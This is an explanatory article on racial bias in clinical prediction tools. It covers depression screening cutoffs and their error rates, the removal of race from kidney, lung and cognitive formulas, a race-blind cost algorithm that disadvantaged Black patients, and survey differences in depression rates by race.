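# Racial bias in clinical prediction tools and the case for race-specific depression thresholds

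## What is a depression threshold, and what does race record in medical data?

Clinical prediction tools are questionnaires, formulas and computer models that estimate whether a patient has an illness or will develop one. Examples include a one-page depression form and an AI model that estimates suicide risk from medical records. A tool has a racial bias, in the statistical sense, when its errors differ between racial groups. For example, it may miss more of the ill people in one group or raise more false alarms in another. Most of the research on such differences comes from the United States and compares Black and White patients. One possible remedy is a race-specific cutoff, where the score that marks a patient as possibly depressed would depend on the race in the patient's record.

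### Diagnosis and screening

American clinicians diagnose depression with the American Psychiatric Association's *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders* (DSM). It lists nine symptoms: depressed mood, loss of interest or pleasure, a change in weight or appetite, disturbed sleep, physical agitation or slowing, fatigue, feelings of worthlessness or guilt, poor concentration, and recurrent thoughts of death or suicide. A major depressive episode requires at least five during the same two weeks, including depressed mood or loss of interest. The symptoms must also cause significant distress or interfere with work or social life, according to SAMHSA's *Impact of the DSM-IV to DSM-5 Changes* (2016), a US government comparison of two editions of the manual. The clinician must then rule out other explanations, such as a drug, an underactive thyroid or a history of mania.

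These criteria do not mention race. The closest they come is a note on bereavement and other serious losses, which UpToDate's *DSM-5-TR diagnostic criteria for a major depressive episode* (2024) reprints from the current edition. Clinicians should weigh a grieving person's history and the "cultural norms for the expression of distress" when judging whether grief has become depression, but the required number of symptoms is five for everyone.

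Screening, by contrast, means giving a questionnaire with a preset cutoff to patients not yet identified as possibly depressed, then assessing those who screen positive (Negeri, Levis and colleagues, 2021, *Accuracy of the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 for screening to detect major depression*). The most common questionnaire in general practice is the nine-item Patient Health Questionnaire (PHQ-9), which has one item for each DSM symptom. Patients rate how often each symptom has bothered them over the past two weeks, from 0 (not at all) to 3 (nearly every day). Totals run from 0 to 27, and the standard cutoff is 10.

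The PHQ-9 covers the DSM's symptoms of major depression but doesn't apply its diagnostic rules. A patient who has poor sleep, low energy and poor appetite nearly every day, and trouble concentrating on several days, scores 10 points and screens positive. But without low mood or loss of interest, that patient cannot have a major depressive episode under the DSM's rules. People who do meet the DSM's criteria can also score lower than expected. Five symptoms "nearly every day" ought to produce 15 points, or a few less where the DSM's wording is looser (weight change and thoughts of death). Yet in the data of Negeri and colleagues, only 52% of the people whom interviewers diagnosed with major depression scored 15 or more, and only 67% scored 13 or more. Some of that gap may be because up to two weeks could pass between questionnaire and interview, but many people evidently report less on the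 form than they tell an interviewer. If equally depressed people from different groups answer an item differently, which statisticians call differential item functioning, the same total will mean different things in each group.

Two other questionnaires matter for the evidence on race. Clinics that treat pregnant women and new mothers often use the Edinburgh Postnatal Depression Scale (EPDS). It has ten statements about the past week and a total score from 0 to 30 (*A mixed-methods study protocol*). Levis, Negeri and colleagues (2020), in *Accuracy of the Edinburgh Postnatal Depression Scale (EPDS) for screening*, found the best combined accuracy at a cutoff of 11. They suggest 13 for clinics seeking to identify women with more severe symptoms, and a lower cutoff for clinics that mainly want to avoid missing anyone. Population surveys often use the Center for Epidemiologic Studies Depression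 Scale (CES-D), which has 20 items about the past week, a range of 0 to 60 and a usual cutoff of 16. Vilagut, Forero and colleagues (2016), in *Screening for Depression in the General Population*, pooled 28 studies of the CES-D and warned against using it alone to diagnose depression.

Researchers often ignore that warning and report the share of people above a cutoff as the share who are depressed. Köse, Petzold and colleagues (2025), in *Prevalence Estimation Using a Depression Screening Tool*, note that this can overstate the true figure two- or threefold. In *Depression prevalence based on the Edinburgh Postnatal Depression Scale*, which covers 7,315 participants from 29 studies, 27.8% scored 9 or more on the EPDS, while interviews found major depression in 9.0%. So when a survey finds more "depression" in one racial group than another, it's worth checking whether the figures come from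 interviews or only from screening scores.

### How to measure a tool's errors

Researchers count a tool's errors by comparing its results with a reference standard, which for depression is usually a diagnosis from a structured interview. *Sensitivity* is the share of ill people whom the tool flags, and *specificity* is the share of well people whom it doesn't flag. The *base rate* is the share of a group that has the illness. The *positive predictive value* is the share of flagged people who are ill.

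Suppose a clinic screens 1,000 patients, 10% of whom are depressed, with a tool whose sensitivity and specificity are both 85%. (Negeri and colleagues report those figures for the PHQ-9 at a cutoff of 10, and 10% of their 44,503 participants had major depression.) The clinic flags 85 of the 100 depressed patients and misses 15. It also wrongly flags 15% of the 900 patients who are not depressed, which is 135 people. Even though the test is fairly good, only 85 of the 220 patients who screen positive are depressed, a positive predictive value of 39%.

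The table repeats the exercise at other cutoffs, using the sensitivity and specificity that Negeri and colleagues found at each.

| PHQ-9 cutoff | Sensitivity | Specificity | Cases found | Cases missed | False alarms | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 98% | 53% | 98 | 2 | 423 | 19% |
| 8 | 92% | 74% | 92 | 8 | 234 | 28% |
| 10 | 85% | 85% | 85 | 15 | 135 | 39% |
| 12 | 75% | 90% | 75 | 25 | 90 | 45% |
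| 15 | 52% | 96% | 52 | 48 | 36 | 59% |

Lowering the cutoff from 10 to 8 finds seven more cases and adds 99 false alarms, about 14 for each extra case. That may well be worthwhile if a positive screen leads to a short, friendly conversation, but it probably isn't if it uses up the only psychiatric appointment that month.

The standard cutoff of 10 is the score at which the sum of sensitivity and specificity is highest, and it was not chosen by weighing those consequences. Negeri and colleagues say explicitly that there is no clinical reason to choose a cutoff that way. The method still implies a relative weight for missed cases and false alarms, though nobody chose it. With a base rate of 10%, one percentage point of sensitivity is one patient in the example and one point of specificity is nine, so adding the two together treats a missed case as nine times as bad as a false alarm. With a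 base rate of 20%, it treats a missed case as four times as bad.

A positive result is also more likely to be correct where depression is more common. With the same cutoff of 10 and the same accuracy, Negeri and colleagues calculate a positive predictive value of 23% where 5% of patients are depressed and 65% where 25% are.

A cutoff is a score, whereas a *risk threshold* is the probability of illness at which a clinician acts. A clinician who would accept nine false alarms to find one case should act at a risk of 10%, because one in ten patients at that risk is ill. Converting a score into a risk requires the base rate of depression in the patient's group. In the PHQ-9 data, roughly 4% of depressed people and 3% of the others score exactly 10. A patient with that score has about a 13% chance of being depressed if the group's base rate is 10%, and about a 25% chance if it is 20%. These results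 are rough because the inputs are whole percentages. A clinic with a risk threshold of 20% would act on the second patient but not the first, although both scored 10.

Two further measures apply mainly to models that produce a probability or a ranking. The *AUC* (area under the curve) is the probability that a tool ranks a randomly chosen ill person above a randomly chosen well one. It is 0.5 for a coin toss and 0.90 for the PHQ-9 in the studies with the most careful interviews. *Calibration* is how closely predicted risks match actual outcomes. In a well-calibrated model, about 20 of every 100 patients with an estimated risk of 20% are ill. A model can have an excellent AUC and poor calibration. Doubling every risk predicted by a well-calibrated model, for example, would leave the ranking unchanged but make the probabilities too high.

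All of these figures depend on the reference standard. In semi-structured interviews, trained clinicians can follow up on answers and use their judgment. In fully structured ones, a lay interviewer reads from a script. At a cutoff of 10, Negeri and colleagues found a sensitivity of 85% against semi-structured interviews and 64% against most fully structured ones. They attribute the gap to scripted interviews diagnosing depression in some people who don't have it, whom the PHQ-9 then appears to miss. AI research sometimes uses an even weaker reference standard. In *From Sparse Representations to Behavioral Insights for Multimodal Depression Assessment*, Hu, Song and colleagues (2026) tested a model that looks for depression in speech and facial behaviour. One of their two datasets, the common benchmark DAIC-WOZ, comes with scores from the PHQ-8, an eight-item version of the PHQ-9. A model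 that does well on such scores has learned to predict questionnaire results, including their errors.

Accuracy also varies between populations. Köse and colleagues looked at a national US health survey in which 788 of 8,301 adults, or 9.5%, scored 10 or more on the PHQ-9. If specificity were 85%, 15% would have screened positive even if no one had been depressed. Specificity must therefore be higher in the general population than in the diagnostic studies, and the example above may overestimate false alarms there.

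Negeri and colleagues tested whether accuracy differed by age, sex, the country's level of development and the medical setting, but they did not test race. The best cutoff was 11 for women and 9 for men. They advised against separate cutoffs because combined accuracy at those scores was within one or two percentage points of that at a cutoff of 10. A difference in best cutoffs between groups is therefore weak evidence for using separate ones until someone shows how much accuracy that would gain.

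### What the race field contains

A race-specific cutoff requires a race for every patient, which in practice comes from the medical record. Some patients enter their own race, while for others staff enter the race they perceive. *Role and Use of Race in AI/ML Models Related to Health* (Were, Li and colleagues, 2025) points out that this affects the quality of the data, and that errors in US administrative databases are more common for non-White patients. The share of missing entries can also vary widely between racial groups in the same dataset. A wrong entry would give a patient the cutoff for another group, which would happen more often to non-White patients, and a missing entry would leave the patient without a cutoff.

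Racial categories also change over time and differ between countries. The US Office of Management and Budget, which sets the categories for the federal government, recently added "Middle Eastern or North African". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Race*, earlier US censuses treated Filipino, Hindu and Korean as races, and the Asian category once left out Asian Indians. The article also cites the philosopher Michael Root, who observes that a person who counts as Black in the United States would probably not count as Black in Brazil. Some people identify with more than one race, so it is unclear which cutoff would apply to them.

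For reasons like these, most scholars regard race as a way societies classify people, with real effects on how those people live. Were and colleagues add that race does not map onto discrete genetic categories and that model builders should not use it as a proxy for genetic variation. Ancestry, meaning where a person's forebears came from, differs from race, and a single racial label can cover very different ancestries. For example, a form with one box for "Black" groups the descendants of people enslaved in America with recent immigrants from anywhere in Africa.

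A minority of philosophers and biologists at least partly disagree. They accept that no single gene separates one race from another, but argue that many genes together sort people into clusters that roughly follow continents. Quayshawn Spencer, for instance, holds that five such populations match the US government's racial categories. Critics usually reply that the researcher chooses the number of clusters. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a program set to find four groups produces European, Asian, Amerindian and African ones, while a program set to find two produces only the African and Amerindian ones.

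Ian Hacking defends recruiting African American bone marrow donors for African American patients because a match is more likely. Dorothy Roberts objects that racial categories in medicine lend support to the idea of a biological hierarchy. Hacking's argument is a good one for bone marrow, where the match is genetic, but it gives little support for using race to interpret a depression questionnaire, which records how people answer nine items about their mood, sleep and energy.

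When race predicts something about a patient's health, the more likely reason is often some other factor correlated with race. Were and colleagues cite a model for predicting deaths in hospital whose predictions for Black patients improved after its developers added information such as income, wealth, language and education.

### Where race can enter a decision

A model that uses race as an input, alongside others such as age or past diagnoses, is race-aware, and one that does not is race-blind. A laboratory or clinic can instead apply a race adjustment, which changes a finished result by a factor that depends on the patient's race, as older kidney and lung formulas did. Or it can leave the score unchanged and use a race-specific cutoff.

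These three policies can lead to the same decisions. Lowering the PHQ-9 cutoff from 10 to 8 for one group flags exactly the same patients as adding two points to that group's scores. A race-aware model with a single risk threshold can have a similar effect. In the earlier example, two patients with the same score of 10 fell on opposite sides of a 20% threshold because their groups had different base rates. An objection to treating patients with identical answers differently therefore applies to all three policies. They differ in how visible the effect of race is. A race-specific cutoff leaves the patient's own score in the record for the next doctor to read, while an adjustment overwrites it unless the clinic keeps both numbers. In a complex model, the effect of race can be hard to see.

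Checking a tool's errors by race differs from using a race-specific cutoff because it changes no patient's result. An auditor compares sensitivity, specificity or calibration between groups. The audit still relies on the race field, but an occasional wrong entry only makes a group average slightly less accurate, whereas under a race-specific cutoff it can change a patient's care.

*Accuracy of the Whooley questions and the Edinburgh Postnatal Depression Scale*, a study of women in early pregnancy, reports no evidence that the EPDS separated depressed from non-depressed women better in some of five ethnicity categories than in others. This is mildly reassuring, but only 147 of the women had depression by interview, so the study could easily have missed a real difference in one of the smaller categories. The test also compared how well the scores ranked women within each category. Even if the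 scores rank women equally well in every category, a shared cutoff could still miss a larger share of depressed women in some categories than in others.

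## What happened when medical formulas adjusted for race, and when they stopped?

Medicine has tried race adjustment before, mostly outside psychiatry. For about two decades, American laboratories multiplied Black patients' estimated kidney function by a fixed factor. Lung-function tests and some cognitive tests also used different standards for different races. Most laboratories have since stopped adjusting kidney estimates for race, so there is now evidence on who gained and who lost under each approach.

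### The kidney formula

The glomerular filtration rate (GFR) is the speed at which the kidneys filter blood. Measuring it directly is slow, because staff have to give the patient a marker substance and track how quickly the body clears it. Laboratories therefore calculate an estimate, the eGFR, from the blood level of creatinine, a waste product of muscle that builds up as the kidneys fail. An eGFR that stays below 60 for three months means chronic kidney disease of stage 3 or worse. Once the eGFR falls to 20 or below, an American patient can start building up time on the transplant waiting list even if they are not on dialysis.

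The first widely used formula, from 1999, multiplied the result by 1.210 if the patient was Black, because Black people in the underlying data had higher creatinine than others with the same measured GFR. *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* (Obayemi, Fonteh and colleagues, 2026) reports that the formula's developers explained the difference by claiming that "on average, black persons have greater muscle mass than white persons". A 2009 successor reduced the multiplier to 1.159.

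Later studies have repeatedly found the difference in creatinine, but the explanation for it has not held up well. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Vyas, Eisenstein and Jones, 2020) cites an analysis of kidney patients in which nutrition and body composition did not account for the difference. The multiplier therefore corrected for a real average difference of unknown cause, and it applied in full to every Black patient, regardless of how muscular they were.

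For a 55-year-old man with a creatinine of 3.6 milligrams per decilitre, the 2009 formula gives an eGFR of 17.9 if he is White. If he is Black, the result is 17.9 × 1.159, or 20.8, and he does not yet qualify for the waiting list. The table shows the same calculation at other creatinine levels, along with results from the formula that replaced the 2009 one in 2021.

| Creatinine (mg/dL), man aged 55 | 2009 formula, not Black | 2009 formula, Black | 2021 formula, everyone |
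|---|---|---|---|
| 3.2 | 20.7 | 24.0 | 22.0 |
| 3.4 | 19.2 | 22.3 | 20.5 |
| 3.6 | 17.9 | 20.8 | 19.1 |
| 3.8 | 16.8 | 19.5 | 17.9 |

Under the 2009 formula, a White man of this age reached the transplant threshold at a creatinine of about 3.3, and a Black man at about 3.7. Under the 2021 formula, both reach it at about 3.5.

### The 2020 review

Vyas and colleagues listed 13 race-adjusted tools from across medicine in a *New England Journal of Medicine* article that did much to turn scattered complaints about the kidney formula into a general campaign against race adjustment. The table below includes some of these tools.

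| Tool | Effect of race on the result | Harm that Vyas and colleagues feared |
|---|---|---|
| Heart failure risk score | Adds 3 points of risk if the patient is not Black | Less specialist care for Black patients |
| Heart surgery calculator | Raises a low-risk patient's chance of dying in a bypass operation from 0.492% to 0.586% if Black | Surgeons steer Black patients away from surgery |
| Calculator for vaginal birth after a caesarean | Lowers the predicted chance of success if Black or Hispanic | More repeat caesareans |
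| Kidney stone score | Adds 3 of 13 possible points if not Black | Less thorough testing of Black patients |
| Fracture risk calculator | Multiplies a woman's risk by 0.43 if Black, 0.50 if Asian and 0.53 if Hispanic | Later treatment for osteoporosis |

The heart failure score lowers Black patients' estimated risk and the surgery calculator raises it, yet the feared result in both cases is less treatment. Doctors may be less likely to treat an illness when the risk of dying from it looks low, and less likely to operate when the risk of dying in surgery looks high. Nobody can therefore tell whom an adjustment will hurt just from whether it raises or lowers estimated risk. A later overview, KFF's *Use of Race in Clinical Diagnosis and Decision Making*, includes a common calculator that estimates a higher risk of heart attack and stroke for Black patients than for otherwise similar patients,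 which may lead doctors to prescribe them more statins.

Most of the harms in the 2020 article are predictions. Vyas and colleagues usually write that a tool "may" or "could" direct care away from Black patients, and for most of the 13 tools they cite no study that measured such an effect. Their criticism of how developers justified the adjustments is stronger. The developers of the kidney stone score didn't suggest why Black patients would have fewer stones, and when other researchers tested the score on new patients, race did not predict stones. The surgeons behind the heart surgery calculator said they didn't know why outcomes differed by race, but included race because it improved the predictions.

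Vyas and colleagues accept that an adjustment might be justified if genetic differences explained the gap, but they think this is very unlikely. They consider the effects of racism, such as chronic stress, a more likely cause. They propose that doctors ask whether an adjustment is based on robust evidence, whether there is a plausible causal mechanism for it, and whether it would reduce or worsen health inequities. They also want researchers to keep recording race and studying outcomes by race.

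### The 2021 replacement and its accuracy

In 2020 the National Kidney Foundation and the American Society of Nephrology set up a joint task force on the kidney formula. Obayemi and colleagues recount that some of those involved saw removing race as an unscientific concession to activists, while others thought it unscientific to sort patients into Black and non-Black. In 2021 the task force recommended removing race from the formula.

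The simplest way to remove race would have been to delete the multiplier and give everyone the non-Black result. But this would have underestimated the kidney function of Black patients, whose creatinine really is higher on average. The developers instead fitted a new formula to the pooled data of both groups. For a man whose creatinine is above 0.9, the version printed in *Role of Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate in Clinical Research* reduces to:

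eGFR = 142 × (creatinine ÷ 0.9)^−1.2 × 0.9938^age

*New creatinine- and cystatin C-based equations to estimate GFR without race* (2021) describes a new formula that its developers built from 10 studies with 8,254 participants and tested against directly measured GFR in 4,050 others. The 2009 formula had overestimated the GFR of Black participants in the test group by a median of 3.7 points and that of other participants by 0.5. Without its race multiplier, it would have underestimated Black participants' GFR by 7.1 points. The new formula underestimated their GFR by 3.6 points and overestimated everyone else's by 3.9.

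Judged only on accuracy, the change is hard to defend. The typical error for Black patients stayed about the same size but changed direction, and the error for everyone else grew. The gap between the groups widened from about 3 points to 7.5. *Retaining Race in Chronic Kidney Disease Diagnosis and Treatment*, which defends the old approach, objects mainly that under the 2021 formula, a Black and a non-Black patient with the same eGFR tend to have quite different true kidney function. The health economist Anirban Basu cites the same loss of accuracy in *This One Factor Could Make Or Break How Useful AI Will Be* to argue that leaving race out of diagnostic algorithms can worsen inequity.

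The better argument for the new formula is that underestimating kidney function may be preferable to overestimating it in Black patients. An overestimate delays a patient's diagnosis and place on the transplant list, while an underestimate brings them forward, and Black Americans are over three times as likely as White Americans to develop kidney failure. But an underestimate can also lead to unnecessary treatment, as defenders of the old formula had warned, or rule out a drug. In one diabetes clinic, the share of Black patients whose kidney results ruled out metformin rose only slightly under the new formula, from 8.02% to 8.36%, according to *Impact of Removing Race Coefficient from Glomerular Filtration Rate Estimation Equations*.

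A second blood test, for cystatin C, avoids much of this dilemma. The kidneys also clear cystatin C, but its level doesn't appear to depend on race the way creatinine's does. *Bias and Accuracy of Glomerular Filtration Rate Estimating Equations in the US*, a meta-analysis, found that formulas combining the two substances overestimated GFR by an average of 1.8 points in both Black and non-Black participants. The estimate for Black participants is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from an overestimate of 6.1 to an underestimate of 2.6. The main obstacle is practical, since *Comparison of three creatinine-based equations to predict adverse outcome* describes the cystatin C test as relatively expensive and not widely available.

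### Effects on diagnosis and transplants

Oliver, Nee and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of Race-Free Glomerular Filtration Rate Estimations on CKD Prevalence*, applied both formulas to past blood tests from 1.5 million adults in the US Military Health System. Switching to the new formula raised the number of Black adults classified as having kidney disease of stage 3 or worse by 58%, from 4,147 to 6,556, and lowered the number among all other adults by 30%, from 27,596 to 19,213. Black adults had a lower rate of disease than other adults under the old formula (1.47% against 2.26%) but a higher rate under the new one (2.32% against 1.58%).

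After the change, the number of Black adults with an eGFR below 20, the transplant threshold, rose from 144 to 191, while the number of other adults below it fell from 719 to 515. The drop among other adults was larger than the rise among Black adults. The researchers did not have measurements of true kidney function, so it is unclear whether the people who no longer met the threshold lost access to care they needed.

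The size of the shift varies between studies. Oliver and colleagues found a 58% increase among Black adults, compared with 23% at the University of Washington and 11% in a national survey. They attribute some of the variation to definitions. For example, they required low results over at least 90 days, while the other two studies relied on a single test.

Their data also show that a formula that needs race can be unreliable in practice. Race was missing for 467,826 adults, 24% of the full military dataset, and 93% of those adults were women. A laboratory using the 2009 formula would have had to guess which result to report for them.

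A new diagnosis doesn't necessarily change a patient's care. Stanford's hospital system switched formulas in December 2021, and researchers there followed more than 547,000 adults until September 2023. Stanford Health Policy's *Removing Race Adjustment in Chronic Kidney Disease Care* reports that referrals and visits to kidney specialists did not change for Black patients or anyone else. The researchers point out that doctors don't base decisions on eGFR alone, and that insurance, income and access to care also matter.

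The kidney transplant list is different because the kidney function estimate itself determines when a patient's waiting time begins. The national transplant network banned race-based formulas for this purpose in July 2022. From January 2023, it also required hospitals to search the old records of Black patients already on the list. If the race-free estimate had fallen to 20 while the race-adjusted one was still above it, the patient received credit for the lost waiting time.

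More than 21,000 patients received a credit, with a median of 1.7 years, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *An effort to remedy harm from a race-based kidney test* (2026). The average wait for a kidney is three to five years, so this was a substantial delay. The study behind these figures covered 181,314 candidates, according to HCPLive's *How Rewriting Race-Based GFR Equations Changed Kidney Transplant Access* (2026). When the credits began, the transplant rate among Black candidates rose by 5.3 per 1,000 listings, then slowly declined.

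Because kidneys are scarce, moving some patients up the list should move others down. The researchers found no significant change for other candidates, and a commentator on the study concluded that the policy had not harmed them. That conclusion is a little too confident, because the data are compatible with some harm as well as none. The confidence interval for other candidates extends to a loss of 1.8 transplants per 1,000 listings. There were more than twice as many other candidates as Black candidates, so a loss of that size would offset roughly three quarters of the gain among Black candidates.

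Many patients got no credit for lost waiting time because their old test results could not be found. At Northwestern Medicine in Chicago, Obayemi and colleagues identified 274 Black patients who might have lost time. Of these, 109 received a credit, and 104 did not because the hospital had no qualifying laboratory results for them. Others had died, left the list or already received a kidney. One patient got back 21 years. Nationally, 32% of Black candidates' listings received a credit, according to an analysis reported by CU Anschutz.

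### Lung tests and cognitive tests

In a lung-function test, the patient blows into a spirometer, and the clinic compares the result with the value expected for someone of the same age, sex and height. American spirometers lowered the expected value by 10–15% for Black patients and 4–6% for Asian patients, according to Vyas and colleagues. Suppose the expected volume is 4.0 litres and a patient exhales 3.0 litres, or 75% of the expected volume. A 15% adjustment lowers the expected volume to 3.4 litres, which raises the patient's result to 88%. By a common rule of thumb, results below 80% are abnormal, so the adjustment changes this result from abnormal to normal.

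The adjustment treats the average lung volume of Black people as healthy for Black people. If that average is lower partly because of polluted air, poverty or childhood illness, the adjustment hides damage that a doctor should know about. In 2023 the American Thoracic Society recommended using the same expected values for everyone.

James Diao and colleagues estimated how dropping race from lung-function assessment would affect the United States in *Race Adjustment in Lung-Function Assessment* (2024). Expected values with and without race adjustment predicted symptoms and deaths about equally well, so dropping race did not make predictions less accurate, as it had in the kidney formula. But it would change whether 12.5 million people count as having impaired breathing. Annual disability payments to Black veterans could rise by more than $1 billion, while payments to White veterans could fall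 by about $500 million.

A worse lung test result helps a Black patient who is claiming disability benefits, but it can hurt one who is applying for a job or needs an operation. Some physically demanding occupations, such as firefighting, require a minimum lung function, and Diao and colleagues estimate that dropping race from lung tests could affect the eligibility of more than 2 million people. Surgeons also use the tests to judge whether a person with lung cancer can safely lose part of a lung. When Sidra Bonner and colleagues (2023) described a hypothetical Black patient to surgeons, those who saw race-free results were less likely to recommend removing a whole lobe, the standard operation. *Promoting Anti-Racism in Clinical Practice* describes a New York hospital that dropped race from its kidney results but decided to wait for more data on the alternatives before changing its lung tests.

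Cognitive testing is the closest of these examples to a depression questionnaire, because both depend on how people respond to questions or tasks. Neuropsychologists often compare a patient's score with the average for people of the same age, sex, education and race. Black Americans score lower on average on many of these tests, for reasons that include worse schooling, so a single standard would more often mislabel healthy Black people as impaired. Race-based norms reduce these errors, but they also require a Black patient to score lower than a White patient before a clinician diagnoses a decline.

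That second effect mattered in the National Football League's concussion settlement with retired players, which paid compensation for dementia. Doctors assessing claims commonly used race-based norms. These were designed to protect healthy people from a false diagnosis, but they meant that a Black player could be denied compensation with scores that would have qualified a White player. Two retired players, Kevin Henry and Najeh Davenport, sued in 2020, and in 2021 the league agreed to abandon the norms. The Associated Press reported in August 2022 that, of the first 646 Black players whose tests were rescored, 61 now qualified as having dementia and nearly 250 more qualified for further testing.

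### Where removal stands

By November 2026 the move away from race-based tools had spread well beyond kidney care. *The Movement to Remove Race From Clinical Decision-Making Tools* (2026), a brief from the American health policy organisation KFF, describes a growing number of specialties and institutions that have made the change. It is still incomplete, even for the kidney formula. By October 2022 laboratories were using the race-free 2021 version in 70% of recent reports, but McGovern (2026), in *From Equation to Equity*, describes adoption by health systems as uneven. In June 2026 the National Kidney Foundation (2026) and several pharmacy organisations were still urging hospitals to use the race-free formula for medication decisions, for which many use a different equation dating from the 1970s.

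### A race-blind algorithm that favoured White patients

An algorithm can also disadvantage Black patients without using race. In the best-known example, *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019), Ziad Obermeyer, Brian Powers and colleagues studied a commercial algorithm that American hospitals and insurers used to choose patients for extra help, such as more appointments and dedicated nurses. The algorithm used past insurance claims to predict each patient's medical costs in the following year, and its developers had deliberately excluded race. Patients whose risk score was in the top 3% qualified automatically for the extra help.

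The researchers compared the scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large teaching hospital with the patients' actual health. At the cutoff for automatic enrolment, Black patients had 4.8 chronic illnesses on average and White patients had 3.8, so Black patients had to be sicker to get the same help. Black patients made up 17.7% of those above the cutoff. That share rose to 46.5% in a simulation where the researchers replaced healthier White patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients from below it until the two groups were equally ill at the cutoff.

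The algorithm predicted cost well. At any given score, care for Black and White patients went on to cost about the same. But hospitals were using cost as a stand-in for illness, and the health system spends less on Black patients than on equally ill White patients. Care for a Black patient cost about $1,800 a year less than care for a White patient with the same number of chronic illnesses. Possible reasons include difficulty getting to appointments and distrust of doctors.

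To test this explanation, the researchers trained new models on the same kind of data to predict different outcomes. Black patients made up 14.1% of the patients in the top 3% when the model predicted total cost, and 26.7% when it predicted the number of active chronic illnesses. The algorithm's manufacturer then worked with the researchers on a version that predicted a combination of health and cost. This version reduced the excess illness among Black patients, compared with White patients at the same score, by 84%.

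Vyas and colleagues cite this algorithm as an example of the dangers of race adjustment, but it made no such adjustment. Adding one would hardly have helped, because the cost predictions were already about right for both groups. The harm came from choosing cost as the outcome to predict, whereas the kidney multiplier did harm by raising Black patients' results where a cutoff determined when they could join a waiting list. An auditor who checked only the cost algorithm's inputs, or only how well it predicted cost, would have found nothing wrong. Obermeyer and colleagues found the problem because the hospital had recorded both race and a separate measure of health. A depression model that learns from recorded diagnoses could have the same fault, called label bias, if clinicians miss depression more often in one group than in another.

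## How do rates and diagnoses of depression differ between racial groups?

Surveys that apply the DSM's criteria usually find less major depression among Black Americans than among White Americans. Symptom questionnaires find about as much depression in both groups, or slightly more among Black Americans. Researchers judge questionnaires by how well they match diagnoses, so if interviewers and doctors miss more cases of depression in one group, a questionnaire that detects those cases will look inaccurate in that group.

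### Survey rates

The US agency SAMHSA runs the National Survey on Drug Use and Health every year. Respondents count as having had a major depressive episode if the symptoms they report meet the DSM's five-symptom rule. In 2023, 16.9% of multiracial adults met this definition for the past year, compared with 9.1% of White adults, 8.3% of Hispanic adults, 6.5% of Black adults, 4.8% of Asian adults and 4.2% of American Indian or Alaska Native adults. These figures are not adjusted for age. Depression is most common in young adults, and Black Americans are younger on average than White Americans, so the gap between Black and White adults of the same age is probably wider.

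SAMHSA's *MDE or Serious Thoughts of Suicide in the Past Year among Adolescents* (2025) also gives a lower rate for Black 12- to 17-year-olds (13.5%) than for White 12- to 17-year-olds (19.2%).

The survey's annual report no longer breaks down adult depression by race. NPR's *Teen suicide is on the decline, new federal data shows* (2025) noted that the 2024 edition had dropped the racial comparisons, and SAMHSA's *2025 NSDUH Annual National Report* (2026) presents its estimates by age group. SAMHSA still publishes some figures by race in separate short reports.

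Healio's *Major depressive episode persistence, severity differ by race/ethnicity* (2021) traces the finding of a lower depression rate among Black adults to the National Comorbidity Survey of 1990–1992. The National Survey of American Life, which ran from 2001 to 2003 and is the largest study of Black Americans' mental health, found rates similar to or lower than those among White adults. The table below includes that survey's lifetime figures, as reported in *Major Depressive Disorder*, a summary of research on Black patients.

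Questionnaire surveys give different results. *Symptoms of Anxiety and Depression Among Adults* (Terlizzi and Zablotsky, 2024) reports PHQ-8 results from a 2022 national survey. *Depressive Symptoms among Economically Disadvantaged African American Older Adults* cites another national survey, which uses the PHQ-9.

| Survey and measure | Black adults | White adults |
|---|---|---|
| National Survey on Drug Use and Health, 2023: episode in the past year | 6.5% | 9.1% |
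| National Survey of American Life, 2001–2003: major depression at any time in life | 10.4% (African American), 12.9% (Caribbean) | 17.9% |
| National Health Interview Survey, 2022: PHQ-8 score of 10 or more | 8.1% | 7.8% |
| National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey: depression by PHQ-9 score | 9.2% | 7.9% |

Part of the contrast may come from the different periods the surveys cover. The questionnaires cover the past two weeks, and a period that short is more likely to include part of a long episode than part of a short one. A group with fewer but longer episodes can therefore have as large a share of people depressed at any given time. Black adults' episodes would need to last about 1.4 times as long as White adults' to offset the difference in the 2023 past-year rates (9.1 ÷ 6.5).

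### Persistence and severity

There is some evidence that depression lasts longer in Black adults. Michael William Flores and colleagues pooled answers from 203,295 adults who took part in the drug use and health survey between 2015 and 2019. They counted depression as persistent if someone who had ever had an episode also had one in the past year, and as severe if a past-year episode caused very severe impairment in daily life. After adjusting for age and sex, they found that depression was more often persistent, and more often severe, in Black adults than in White adults. Latino adults did not clearly differ from White adults on either measure, and Asian adults had less severe depression, as Healio reports. The National Survey of American Life had also found depression to be more chronic and disabling among Black adults.

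The persistence result depends on people's memories, because the survey did not follow anyone over time. If Black respondents are more likely to forget or leave out old episodes, a larger share of the episodes they report will be recent, and their depression will look more persistent than it is.

The severity result depends on how severity is defined. In 2023, SAMHSA counted depressive episodes with severe impairment, a looser standard than "very severe." Among adults who had an episode, 68% of Black adults (4.4% out of 6.5%) and 69% of White adults (6.3% out of 9.1%) met that standard. If both results are right, the difference in severity is confined to the most severe cases.

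A survey that misses mild cases in one group can also create this pattern by itself. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 people in each of two groups are depressed, 30 of them very severely. If the survey misses 30 of the 70 milder cases in one group, it records 70 cases there, 43% of them very severe. In the other group it records 100 cases, 30% of them very severe. The first group appears to have less depression but a worse form of it, although the actual rates and severity are the same in both.

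### Differences within the Black population

A single rate for Black Americans also combines groups with quite different rates. *Ethnic diversity and depression within Black America* (Esie, 2022) reports that Caribbean immigrants had the lowest rate of major depression in the National Survey of American Life. Black adults born in the United States to families from the Caribbean had the highest, with nearly twice the lifetime rate of Black adults without recent Caribbean origins.

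Studies that combine these two Caribbean groups can miss both differences because one lowers the average and the other raises it. For example, *Lifetime and Twelve-Month Prevalence, Persistence, and Unmet Treatment Needs* lists an analysis of the same survey that found no difference in lifetime depression between African American and Caribbean women.

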